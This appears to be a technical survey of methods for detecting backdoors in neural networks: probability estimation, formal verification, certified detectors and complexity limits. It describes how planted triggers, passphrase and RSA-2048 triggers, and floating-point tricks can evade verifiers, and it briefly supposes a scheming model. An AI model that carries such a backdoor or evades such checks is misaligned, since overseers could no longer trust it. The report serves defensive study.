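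1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. In this work the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so all the other cumulants are zero.

2. It passes the cumulants through the first table of weights. This step is exact for the cumulants it tracks. If the means are *μ*, the covariances are Σ and the weights are *W*, the new means are *Wμ* and the new covariances are *W*Σ*W*ᵀ. Higher cumulants follow a similar rule.

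3. It passes them through the non-linear function. This step is approximate. The method writes the function as a series of polynomials suited to a bell curve with each neuron's mean and variance, and leaves out the later terms.

4. It repeats the second and third steps for each further layer and returns the mean of the output.

A small example shows why the higher cumulants matter. Two independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 each pass through ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the next neuron computes twice the first output minus the second, its mean is 0.40 and its variance is (4 + 1) × 0.34 = 1.70.

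This neuron's values exceed 3 in 5.0% of cases. Assuming a bell curve gives about 2.3%, which is too low because ReLU produces a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail. A standard correction uses the third cumulant, which measures this lopsidedness, and raises the estimate to 5.1%.

Higher-order cumulants take more computation. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, the full table of third-order cumulants has almost 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form of the highest-order table that reduces the running time by a factor of about *n*, the number of neurons in each layer.

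### Cost and accuracy

One run of such a network takes on the order of *n*² operations, and sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs to reach an error of *ε*, so sampling takes on the order of *n*²/*ε*² operations in total. Wu and colleagues prove that the compressed version of cumulant propagation reaches the same accuracy with on the order of *n*/*ε*² operations.

The proof applies to wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks. It requires a squared error of order 1/*n*² or smaller, though not one that shrinks faster than every power of 1/*n*. The guarantee holds only on average over random weights.

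Both operation counts still grow as 1/*ε*². For an output with a variance of about 1, as in the theorem, reaching an error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ at a width of 256 would take around 10³¹ operations, ignoring constant factors. Rare events have a much smaller variance, and the theorem does not cover outputs that switch between 0 and 1, so only experiments show how the method performs on them.

The main experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the compressed version's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, it was less accurate than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Errors build up from layer to layer in this method but not in sampling. The advantage was generally smaller when measured by running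 time, which Wu and colleagues attribute to inefficient code.

The rare-event test replaced the last non-linear function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Cumulant propagation up to the third order took about as much compute as 5,695 random samples, which can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,695. The method's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. By the usual formula, plain sampling would need about 6 million samples for that accuracy, which is roughly 1,000 times as much compute.

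Cumulant propagation outperformed the alternatives until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. For small enough probabilities, no tested method did significantly better than always answering zero. The passphrase's density is about two million times smaller than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The calculation could also help remove rare failures. Its result changes smoothly with the weights, so a developer could train a network to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output even if that output never appears in a sample. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate another one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because its guarantees hold for random networks and not for partly trained ones.

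ARC has also started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the estimators, again for networks with random weights.

### Would a planted trigger survive the approximation?

Wu and colleagues did not test a backdoored network, but we can infer what might happen from a calculation with the passphrase. Suppose a neuron adds three signals, one for each token, and each signal is 1 if its token is in place and 0 otherwise. The backdoor fires if the total exceeds 2.5.

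Each signal is 1 with probability 1/50,000, so the total has a mean of 0.00006 and a standard deviation of 0.0077. The threshold is about 323 standard deviations above the mean. If the total were normally distributed with the same mean and variance, it would exceed the threshold with a probability of about 10⁻²²⁶⁰⁰, while the true probability is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The third-order correction, which worked well in the ReLU example, changes this estimate by a factor of less than 10¹⁰. In practice, the estimator would return zero for the backdoored network, as it would for a clean one.

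A trigger made up of many common conditions would be easier to detect. For the 47 coin tosses, with a threshold of 46.5, the bell-curve approximation gives a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. This is about 1,400 times too high, but overestimating the probability is safer than underestimating it. The approximation fails for the passphrase because each of its three conditions is very rare.

The passphrase's probability becomes easy to estimate again if the estimator has an explanation of the neuron as a check for three independent tokens, since it can then multiply their probabilities. Finding that explanation is the hard part. The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for networks with worst-case weights, even two-layer ones, because the largest cumulants may be of high order and the method would omit them.

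In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center describes its plan to monitor the training of such networks and record each piece of structure as it appears. It considers this necessary for estimates that can withstand an adversary, because an attacker might be able to disguise the finished weights. It also says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate. A buyer who receives only the finished weights couldn't use this plan, and a supplier who planted the backdoor would also control the training record.

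### Is the task feasible?

A former ARC researcher doubts that low probability estimation can work for real language models. In one of the researcher's examples, a chatbot receives ten random dictionary words as its prompt, and the task is to estimate the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with a particular threat. A huge number of unlikely stories could lead to that ending, and there is no obvious way to add up their probabilities. If the chatbot can search the web as it writes, the probability also depends on what is on the internet.

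ARC usually replies that the estimates only have to be as good as whatever information about the probability the model already contains. The former researcher spent a year at ARC without finding a clear meaning for this standard. On one reading, it means extracting the probability that a scheming model uses when it plans to misbehave. That would require reading the model's beliefs, and calculations over a whole input distribution would help little with that.

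The researcher also pointed out that ARC had little evidence at the time, only an extrapolation method that performed worse than importance sampling and a mathematical result in a toy setting. The 2026 work on random networks is a partial answer, because it shows calculation beating sampling by a wide margin on a rare-event problem, but it doesn't cover the chatbot example, which involves a trained model and a long output. ARC's executive director has since put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.

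### A trigger that nobody can sample

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two secret primes. A model could behave well until a prompt contains those primes and then cause a catastrophe. It could easily recognise them by multiplying them, but finding them is extremely hard. A random string of 1,024 bits would match one of the primes with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. A perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe on random strings would therefore be far below any reasonable tolerance, and training the model to reduce it would probably have no effect.

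The Alignment Research Center uses this example itself, and responds by allowing input distributions that nobody can sample from. "Prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a precise description even if no one knows the factors, and the backdoor fires every time under that distribution. Importance sampling would still have to find the factors, but an estimator that works from the weights might not, because it could analyze what the model does after the multiplication check succeeds.

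So far this is only a requirement for a future method, and the former researcher knew of no proposed solution. A verifier would also have to identify that distribution, or find the multiplication check in the weights, before estimating anything.

### Where the input distribution comes from

The LessWrong essay that criticises the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for fixing the input distribution in advance also points out that ARC's formal statements use uniformly random bits, while real inputs are photographs or conversations. ARC answers that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, and that the estimator can treat this generator as the first part of the network. The essay objects that the generator's outputs may not match the inputs seen in deployment either.

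Errors in the distribution matter most when an estimator multiplies probabilities. The former researcher imagines a model that misbehaves if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000, multiplying the three probabilities gives 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, which would make the actual probability much higher. That correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, so an analysis of the weights might not reveal it. ARC holds that an explanation should include any such correlation represented in the model, but can't be expected to do better.

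In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center proposes learning the input distribution from samples but analysing the model by calculation. It argues that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, but nothing has optimised the outside world this way. In a simple case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance and an unknown mean. The verifier estimates the mean from *T* samples, then calculates the network's average output. The squared error shrinks as 1/*T*, as with plain sampling, but is smaller for the same *T*.

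ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem. The proposal also assumes that the inputs don't come from an attacker. That assumption is reasonable for accidental activation, but samples of earlier prompts contain no information about when an attacker will send the passphrase.

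## Can formal verification prove that no trigger exists?

Calculating *p* requires an input distribution, but an attacker can send any input. Formal verification needs no distribution because it covers every pattern the trigger could take. A 3 × 3 patch in a 28 × 28 greyscale image has nine pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so there are 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, ways to fill it. The patch fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, which makes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ possible triggers. Trying them all on one image would take about 100 billion years at a million tests a second. A verifier can sometimes rule out all the fillings at one position with a single pass through the network's layers.

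### Bounds on every filling at once

This technique, bound propagation, sends ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Each patch pixel starts with the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every other pixel keeps its value in the image. A weighted sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and inputs with negative weights are at the bottom, and it is smallest when these are reversed. ReLU replaces a negative end of a range with zero. In the last layer, each label has a range of possible scores. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, no choice of values for the patch pixels can produce the target label.

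The rarity of the trigger doesn't affect verification. Even if only one of the 4.7 × 10²¹ fillings sets off a backdoor, the scores it produces lie inside the calculated ranges, so the verifier can't certify the image as safe. The calculation takes the same time however many fillings set off the backdoor.

The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose one pixel *x* can vary between 0 and 1. One neuron computes ReLU(*x* − 0.5), another computes ReLU(0.5 − *x*), and a third adds the two results. The first two each range from 0 to 0.5, so the verifier calculates a range of 0 to 1 for the sum. The true maximum is 0.5, because the first two neurons are never both positive. If the network output the target label only when the sum exceeded 0.8, no attack would exist, but the verifier couldn't rule one out and would return "unknown".

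Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. When the input *z* of a ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5, its output is at most 0.5*z* + 0.25. The first neuron is therefore at most 0.5*x*, and the second is at most 0.5 − 0.5*x*. Adding these upper bounds cancels *x* and gives 0.5. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used methods, calculate linear bounds of this kind for whole networks. These bounds are rarely exact, because replacing each ReLU with straight lines can add error.

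If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. In the example, one of the first two neurons is always zero when *x* is below 0.5, and the other is always zero when *x* is above 0.5. The calculation is exact in both cases. Splitting on every uncertain neuron would make the verifier complete for ReLU networks, but *n* such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, and the exact problem is NP-complete.

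### One patch for several images

It is usually impossible to prove that no patch can change the label of one particular image, because many clean networks have such a patch. The patch is a backdoor only if it also works on most other images. Pham and Sun therefore check several images together. They present their method as the first to verify formally that a network has no backdoor with a success rate above a chosen threshold.

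The verifier starts with a target label, a patch position and a set of *K* images. It lets the nine patch pixels in the first image vary, keeps the other 775 fixed, and calculates DeepPoly bounds. If these bounds rule out the target label, no patch at this position can work on all *K* images, and the verifier moves to the next position. Otherwise it generates the constraints for a successful attack: the patch pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the neurons must stay within their bounds, and the target's score must be higher than every other score.

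The method does the same for the other images and combines the conditions. The patch pixels are the same nine variables in every image, so a constraint solver can look for one set of pixel values that meets all the conditions. Every real trigger meets them, because the bounds include every value the network can produce. If the solver shows that no pixel values meet them at any of the 676 positions, no patch of this size can fool the network on every image in the set.

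If the solver finds a filling, it may be a false alarm caused by loose bounds, so the verifier tests it on the actual images. If it fails there, the verifier searches for a real trigger by adjusting the patch to raise the target's score. If this search also fails, the answer for the set is "unknown", unless the verifier finds a trigger at another position.

### From sets of images to a success rate

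A planted trigger may fail on a few images, so proving that no patch fools every image in one set doesn't rule out a trigger. Pham and Sun therefore repeat the check on many random sets. A trigger with a success rate of at least 0.9 fools all the images in a random set of five with probability at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At most about 41% of such sets can then have no patch that fools all five images. If the verifier proves clearly more than 41% of the sets safe, the network probably has no such trigger.

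A sequential test determines when there is enough evidence to accept the network. It compares a safe share one percentage point above 0.41 with a share one point below. Each set proved safe multiplies the evidence for the higher share by about 1.05, and each set not proved safe divides it by about 1.03. The test accepts the network when the evidence reaches 99 to 1. If every set is proved safe, this takes 95 sets, which is the number Pham and Sun report for label 0 in a small network. Label 2 took 188 sets. By the same arithmetic, the verifier failed to prove 55 of those sets safe, or 29%, well below the 59% or more that a trigger would cause.

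The result is a statistical conclusion based on proofs, not a proof itself. With these settings, the test has about a 1% chance of accepting a network with a trigger that succeeds more than roughly 90.3% of the time. The 0.3 points above 90% come from the one-point margin.

The choice of *K* is a compromise. With *K* = 1, nearly every set has a working patch, so the test can't accept the network. With a large *K*, almost every set is safe even if a backdoor exists, so the test needs more sets to distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. The table gives the minimum number of sets, calculated with the same error settings, and the average running time per target label that Pham and Sun measured on two ReLU networks.

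| *K* | Success rate | Safe share to exceed | Fewest sets | 3 layers of 10 neurons | 5 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 95 | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 150 | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 155 | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (time limit) |

### What the experiments verified

Pham and Sun first tested the check on single sets of images. They used 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data, with ten target labels each, and up to 100 images per set. The verifier proved 455 of the 510 cases safe (89%), including every label for the six largest networks, three of which were convolutional. The 45 smaller networks took between 14 seconds and just under six hours, and the larger ones took between 6 minutes and 4 hours.

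The figure of 455 means that no 3 × 3 patch fools every image in the chosen set, and doesn't refer to a success rate of 0.9. A trigger that works on 99% of images would fail on at least one of 90 images about 60% of the time, so a network with such a trigger could pass this check.

They ran the full success-rate test on only six of the networks because it took so long. The best setting, *K* = 5 with a success rate of 0.9, verified all ten labels for three networks and nine for a fourth. A Tanh network with five layers of 50 neurons reached the ten-hour limit in every setting.

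In another clean network, with three layers of ten Tanh neurons, the verifier found working triggers for labels 2 and 5 when the required success rate was 0.8. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that mislead an ordinary network on many images.

To test the search for triggers, Pham and Sun trained another 45 networks with a white 3 × 3 square stamped on 20% of the training images. The search recovered the exact square in all 33 networks where the backdoor worked, taking 50 seconds on average. In the other 12, the poisoning had failed: the network either gave almost everything the target label or responded to the square less than 80% of the time. But Pham and Sun had selected images on which the planted square worked, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

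### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate for 3 × 3 patches doesn't rule out a 5 × 5 trigger. Pham and Sun suggest choosing a square large enough to cover any suspected shape, but this loosens the bounds, so the verifier may return "unknown". This approach also isn't strictly sound, because the larger square overwrites the pixels around a smaller trigger with the same values in every image, while the real attack leaves them unchanged. The verifier could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on those pixels. It could close this gap by letting the surrounding pixels vary separately in each image, but that would loosen the bounds further.

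The method also assumes that the same pattern appears at the same position in every image. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the verifier can draw its sets from that class. The verifier can also handle a pattern blended into the image at a known strength, because blending is a linear operation. Triggers that adapt to each image are much harder to handle. Pham and Sun give the example of an artificial reflection, which the verifier could model only if the reflection's position were known.

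Ruling out a trigger with a low success rate takes a lot of computation. A trigger that works on half of all images works on every image in a random set of five only 3% of the time, so to rule it out, the verifier must prove about 97% of the sets safe. With the same error settings, this takes at least 223 sets, and each set the verifier fails to prove safe offsets the evidence from about 32 safe ones. An attacker who needs the trigger to work only occasionally could plant a backdoor that this test can't practically rule out.

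Network size also limits verification, because the time needed to compute the bounds grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the number of neurons per layer. A network twice as wide therefore takes about eight times as long. The widest network in the single-set experiment had 1,024 neurons per layer, but the networks in the success-rate test had at most 50. Pham and Sun left text and sound for later work, so their results don't cover the three-token passphrase.

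### Verifying several runs together

A trigger is one pattern that must work on many images, so this is a relational problem, meaning that it involves several runs of the network at once. Suppose the correct label wins by a margin of at least 0.5 + *d* for one image and 0.5 − *d* for another, where *d* is a change between −1 and 1 applied to both images. Setting *d* = −1 could make the first margin negative, and *d* = 1 could make the second negative, so a verifier that checks the images separately can't prove either of them safe. But the two lower bounds add up to 1, so at least one margin is 0.5 or more, and no shared change can make the network misclassify both images.

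*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) applies this reasoning to whole networks. Its verifier, RACoon, combines the images' linear bounds in a weighted sum and adjusts both the weights and the slopes of the bounds to make the guaranteed result as high as possible. The best earlier relational verifier calculated each image's bounds separately and linked only the inputs.

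In tests, RACoon took 20 digit images or 10 CIFAR-10 photographs at a time and calculated a lower bound on accuracy under the worst single change applied to all of them. This bound was higher than the earlier verifier's by at least 3 percentage points, and by up to 16.5 points for digits and 22 for photographs. RACoon took less than 8 seconds per set of digits and less than 12 per set of photographs.

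For one digit classifier, the bound rose from 69% to 85.5%, so no shared change within the permitted limit could fool more than 14.5% of the selected images, on average over ten random sets. This is a much stronger result than ruling out a 90% success rate. However, each pixel could change by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A white square on a black background changes its pixels by 1, so the certificate doesn't cover the classic backdoor patch. Banerjee and Singh also say that RACoon doesn't scale to networks trained on larger collections such as ImageNet.

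*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a program that splits the verification problem into cases, which RACoon doesn't do. SABRE checks a related property, global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs in a region produce similar outputs. It tracks how much each neuron's value differs between the two inputs. It then splits the problem according to whether a difference is positive or negative, choosing the neuron where a split is likely to tighten the final bound most.

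SABRE was tested on 817 problems for networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, an earlier program without splitting, solved 115. SABRE solved another 204, which left almost 500 unsolved within time limits of seven minutes to two hours. On a set of small aircraft-control networks, SABRE solved 67 problems that RaVeN could not, while two versions that split on individual neurons solved 12 and 9. On CIFAR-10, those two versions solved 28 and 31 problems, and SABRE solved 23.

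Fukuda and colleagues did not test backdoor patches. Global robustness covers every pair of inputs in a region instead of a sample of images, but the regions for the image classifiers were small boxes around single images, and a visible patch would usually take an image outside its box. The splitting technique carries over to backdoors, since a trigger shared by several images also creates differences between runs that a verifier could split on.

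### A guarantee about the detector

Another approach is to prove that a scanner will catch a certain kind of backdoor. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes the first detector for image classifiers with such a guarantee. The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times, and records how often the network predicts each label. It then averages these frequencies over the images and uses the highest average as the network's score.

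In a clean classifier, noisy copies of an image mostly keep its label, so no label dominates across images and the score is close to one divided by the number of classes. If a backdoor has a small trigger that still works under noise, many ordinary images lie close to inputs that produce the target label. Noise changes some of them into such inputs, so the target label becomes more frequent. To set the alarm threshold, the detector needs a small collection of clean images, on which it trains up to 100 clean networks for comparison.

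The theorem guarantees detection if

*Δ* < *σ*(Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − *π*)).

Here *Δ* is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noise has standard deviation *σ*, and the alarm threshold is *s*. For each chosen image, the trigger still works on some share of the noisy copies, and *π* is the lowest of these shares. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, with *σ* = 1, *s* = 0.3 and *π* = 0.95, the limit on *Δ* is about 2.17. A single white pixel on a black background (size 1) would be within this limit, but a white 3 × 3 square (size 3) would not.

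If *π* is no higher than *s*, the limit is zero or negative and the guarantee covers nothing. The guarantee therefore excludes triggers that require an exact match, since a little noise would usually stop them working. A buyer also can't check the condition for an unknown trigger, because both *Δ* and *π* depend on the trigger.

Xiang and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean classifiers for each of four image datasets. The triggers were faint random patterns of size at most 0.75.

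| Image collection | Backdoors detected | Backdoors covered by the guarantee | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

The guarantee covers far fewer ordinary patches. For BadNets-style squares on traffic signs, it covered only 5% to 15% of the backdoors, while the detector caught 75% to 90%, depending on its settings. Both fail for WaNet, which warps each image slightly differently, although adding noise to the inputs quickly weakens that attack.

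The false alarm rate also has a guaranteed upper limit. In the strictest setting, this limit approaches 5% as the number of comparison networks grows. It rises to about 24% in the setting with the best coverage in the table, which treats the highest-scoring 20% of the clean comparison networks as outliers. The measured false alarm rates in the table were lower.

### The scale of current verifiers

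VNN-COMP, an annual competition, is the main public test of formal verifiers. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one.

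First place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. In second place was vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT, which follows sets of possible values through the network in a similar way to DeepPoly, came third.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. The benchmark for vision transformers, which have the same general design as language models, used networks with about 70,000 parameters. The smallest language model in Microsoft's trigger-scanning experiments had 270 million parameters.

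The difficulty of a verification problem depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. Verifying a network against tiny changes to one image may be feasible even if letting nine pixels take any value would make the bounds useless. The competition has no benchmark for backdoors, but one would now be possible. Its new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several runs of the same network, which a trigger shared by *K* images requires and the previous version could not do.

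Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples, which are inputs that a tool submits to show that a property is false. Earlier competitions allowed small numerical deviations from the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. The input must now meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software, because computers round numbers.

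### Proofs about real numbers and networks on computers

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation. A sum can therefore depend on the order in which its terms are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

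In ordinary networks such differences are usually harmless, but an attacker can design a network in which they decide the output. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built such a network to fool MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. Their digit classifier had a backdoor that changed the predicted digit whenever the top-left pixel was slightly bright. They used MIPVerify to compute the share of test images that the network could misclassify after a small change. The correct answer was 100%, because brightening that pixel was an allowed change. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

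Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification defends against this particular attack. Relative changes of up to one part in a billion left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. In about half the cases, the change permanently disabled the backdoor. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. They expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

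In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues showed that the problem is more general by proving that a verifier can bound the exact result correctly and still miss a result that the deployed network produces. They then built digit classifiers whose hidden behaviour depended on numerical precision or the order of additions. This behaviour needed no special input, so searching for a patch would not reveal it. One classifier labelled 98.11% of images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another.

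Szász and colleagues ran eight verification methods in ten configurations on four kinds of planted behaviour. Every configuration missed at least two. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono missed two, while MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and all three configurations of β-CROWN missed three. These results bear on two programs already discussed, since Pham and Sun's verifier relies on DeepPoly and the winner of the 2026 competition includes β-CROWN, but Szász and colleagues did not test either program.

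One of the behaviours that every configuration missed would require an unusual order of additions, and it never appeared in the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because few users can list every order their hardware and software might use. A buyer who controls the hardware may reasonably consider this case less urgent than the precision attack, which worked as intended on ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

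Bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if the network always performs its operations in the same known order and the verifier matches that order and the network's precision and rounding. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to limit. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that works for every environment, and a proof for one environment may no longer hold after a seemingly minor change. On one graphics processor, a planted network misclassified almost every image when it processed them one at a time but behaved normally with batches of ten.

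## What can full access to the weights not reveal?

The verifiers in the previous section had access to every weight but still left many problems unsolved. Better programs will solve more of them, but theorems from two fields limit how much these programs can improve. Complexity theorists have proved that any complete method for finding triggers must be slow on some networks. Cryptographers have proved that a supplier can deliver certain kinds of network with a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Both sets of theorems assume that certain well-studied computing problems are hard. Some defences avoid these limits, and several of them work better when the trigger is rarer.

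### Finding a trigger is harder than checking robustness

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. In co-NP, every "no" has such a proof. Robustness checking means deciding whether every input in some region gets the right label. It belongs to co-NP because a single mislabelled input proves that the answer is no. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can translate every other problem in the class into it in polynomial time.

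The search for a trigger has a different form: is there a patch such that, for all inputs that carry it, the network gives the target label? Even someone who has the right patch can't quickly prove that it works, because checking it on all inputs is a co-NP problem. The polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. NP and co-NP problems have one such phrase each and form the first level. The search for a trigger has "there is" followed by "for all", so it belongs to the second level, Σ₂ᵖ.

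In September 2026, Wurm proved that the trigger problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the network uses ReLU and each patch pixel can take only finitely many values. Robustness checking for the same networks is co-NP-complete, one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has two groups of true-or-false variables, *u* and *v*, and a list of clauses such as "*u*₁ or *v*₂ or not *v*₃". Solving it means deciding whether some setting of *u* leaves no setting of *v* that satisfies every clause. Logicians already knew that this problem is complete for the second level. Wurm builds a network whose inputs are the variables (1 for true, 0 for false) and whose output counts the satisfied clauses. The patch covers the *u* inputs, and the network gives the target label whenever at least one clause fails. A trigger is therefore exactly a setting of *u* that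 makes at least one clause fail for every setting of *v*.

For example, the two clauses might be "*u* or *v*" and "*u* or not *v*". If *u* is 0, exactly one clause holds whether *v* is 0 or 1, so the network always gives the target label, and a black patch pixel is a trigger. If *u* is 1, both clauses hold and the network gives a different label. Values of *v* between 0 and 1 don't change this, because rounding an input to 0s and 1s never lowers its count. A program that could quickly find triggers in all such networks could therefore quickly solve all such puzzles.

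### Why many robustness checks are not enough

One way to look for triggers is to pick a patch, use a robustness verifier to check whether it works on every input, and use the result to pick the next patch. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few researchers expect, no complete trigger detector can manage with polynomially many of these checks, even if each one is instant. If one could, the trigger problem would belong to a lower class, the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time given instant answers to NP questions. Because the trigger problem is complete for the second level of the hierarchy, every other problem on that level would then belong to the lower class too, and so would all the higher levels. Wurm points out that scanners such as Neural Cleanse already combine a heuristic search with a check, and that the theorem explains why the search can't be left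 out.

The theorem describes how the work grows as the patch gets larger. Doubling the number of patch pixels squares the number of fillings, and the theorem rules out any general shortcut that avoids this kind of growth. Checking every filling of a 3 × 3 patch is hopeless even without the theorem, because there are 4.7 × 10²¹ of them at each position, whatever the size of the network. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find a patch with, say, a 90% success rate.

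### A trigger that no real patch can produce

Gradient-based scanners let each patch pixel take any value between 0 and 1, even if a real trigger could use only a few values. Wurm gives an example where this produces a false result. The patch is a single pixel *u* that must be black (0) or white (1). The only clause is "*u* or not *u*", with one *u* repeated to fill the clause's three places. The clause holds for both colours, so neither is a trigger.

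Inside the network, one value represents "*u* is true" and falls from 1 to 0 as the pixel darkens from white to mid-grey. Another represents "*u* is false" and falls from 1 to 0 as the pixel brightens from black to mid-grey. At exactly 0.5 both values are 0, so the network counts no satisfied clauses and outputs the target label. A scanner that searches over all greys would therefore report a trigger in a network that has none.

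Wurm suggests that this may be why trigger inversion often returns patterns that nobody planted. This explanation seems less likely for ordinary digital images. In the example, every grey between 0.25 and 0.625 forces the target label, and an image with 256 brightness levels has many greys in that range, so the trigger would be real. The example fits a sticker printed in pure black and white, or text, where a gradient search can pass through points that correspond to no token. Wurm didn't test the idea on trained networks. It is also an open question whether the problem is as hard with continuous pixel values as with a finite set.

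### Does random noise make hard networks easy?

The networks in such proofs have carefully chosen weights, such as exactly 1 or ½. If the difficulty depended on exact coincidences among the weights, a little random noise would remove it. This happens with the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear optimisation problems. It is very slow on a few specially designed problems, but adding noise to them makes it fast on average, which helps explain why it works well in practice.

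*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that exact robustness checking does not become easy when independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias. If a sound and complete verifier took polynomial time on average over this noise, whatever the original network was, then fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few researchers believe is possible. The result holds even when the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the original weights lie between −1 and 1, and the network has one hidden layer whose neurons have at most three inputs each.

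The proof again turns logical formulas into networks. For a formula with *m* clauses, the network's highest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. Soltanalian uses formulas in which either all the clauses can be true at once or at most 90% of them can, because telling these two cases apart is already NP-hard. The safety threshold is halfway between the highest outputs for the two cases, which leaves a margin of *m*/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise grows in proportion to *m*, but at this noise level it almost always stays below the margin. The answer stays correct with probability at least 1 − e^(−*m*/8), which is more than 99.96% for 64 clauses.

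The tiny random weight changes that protected MIPVerify are still useful, but they don't make verification fast. Soltanalian's theorem is about the hardest original networks, so it doesn't show that typical trained ones are hard to verify. It also concerns robustness checking, which has only one "for all", not trigger search.

### What "undetectable" means

A worst-case theorem shows that hard networks exist, but an attacker would also have to be able to produce one. Cryptographers study this with a game. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the referee hands an examiner a clean network, and on tails a backdoored one. The examiner may know exactly how the attack works, but not the random choices the attacker made. The examiner then guesses which kind of network it is. If the guess is right with probability *q*, the examiner's advantage is

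|2*q* − 1|,

so an examiner who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2, and one who guesses at random has an advantage of 0.

A backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time examiner's advantage approaches zero as the network grows. Cryptographers usually require this advantage to shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the network's size. The game has a black-box and a white-box version, which differ in the examiner's access to the network.

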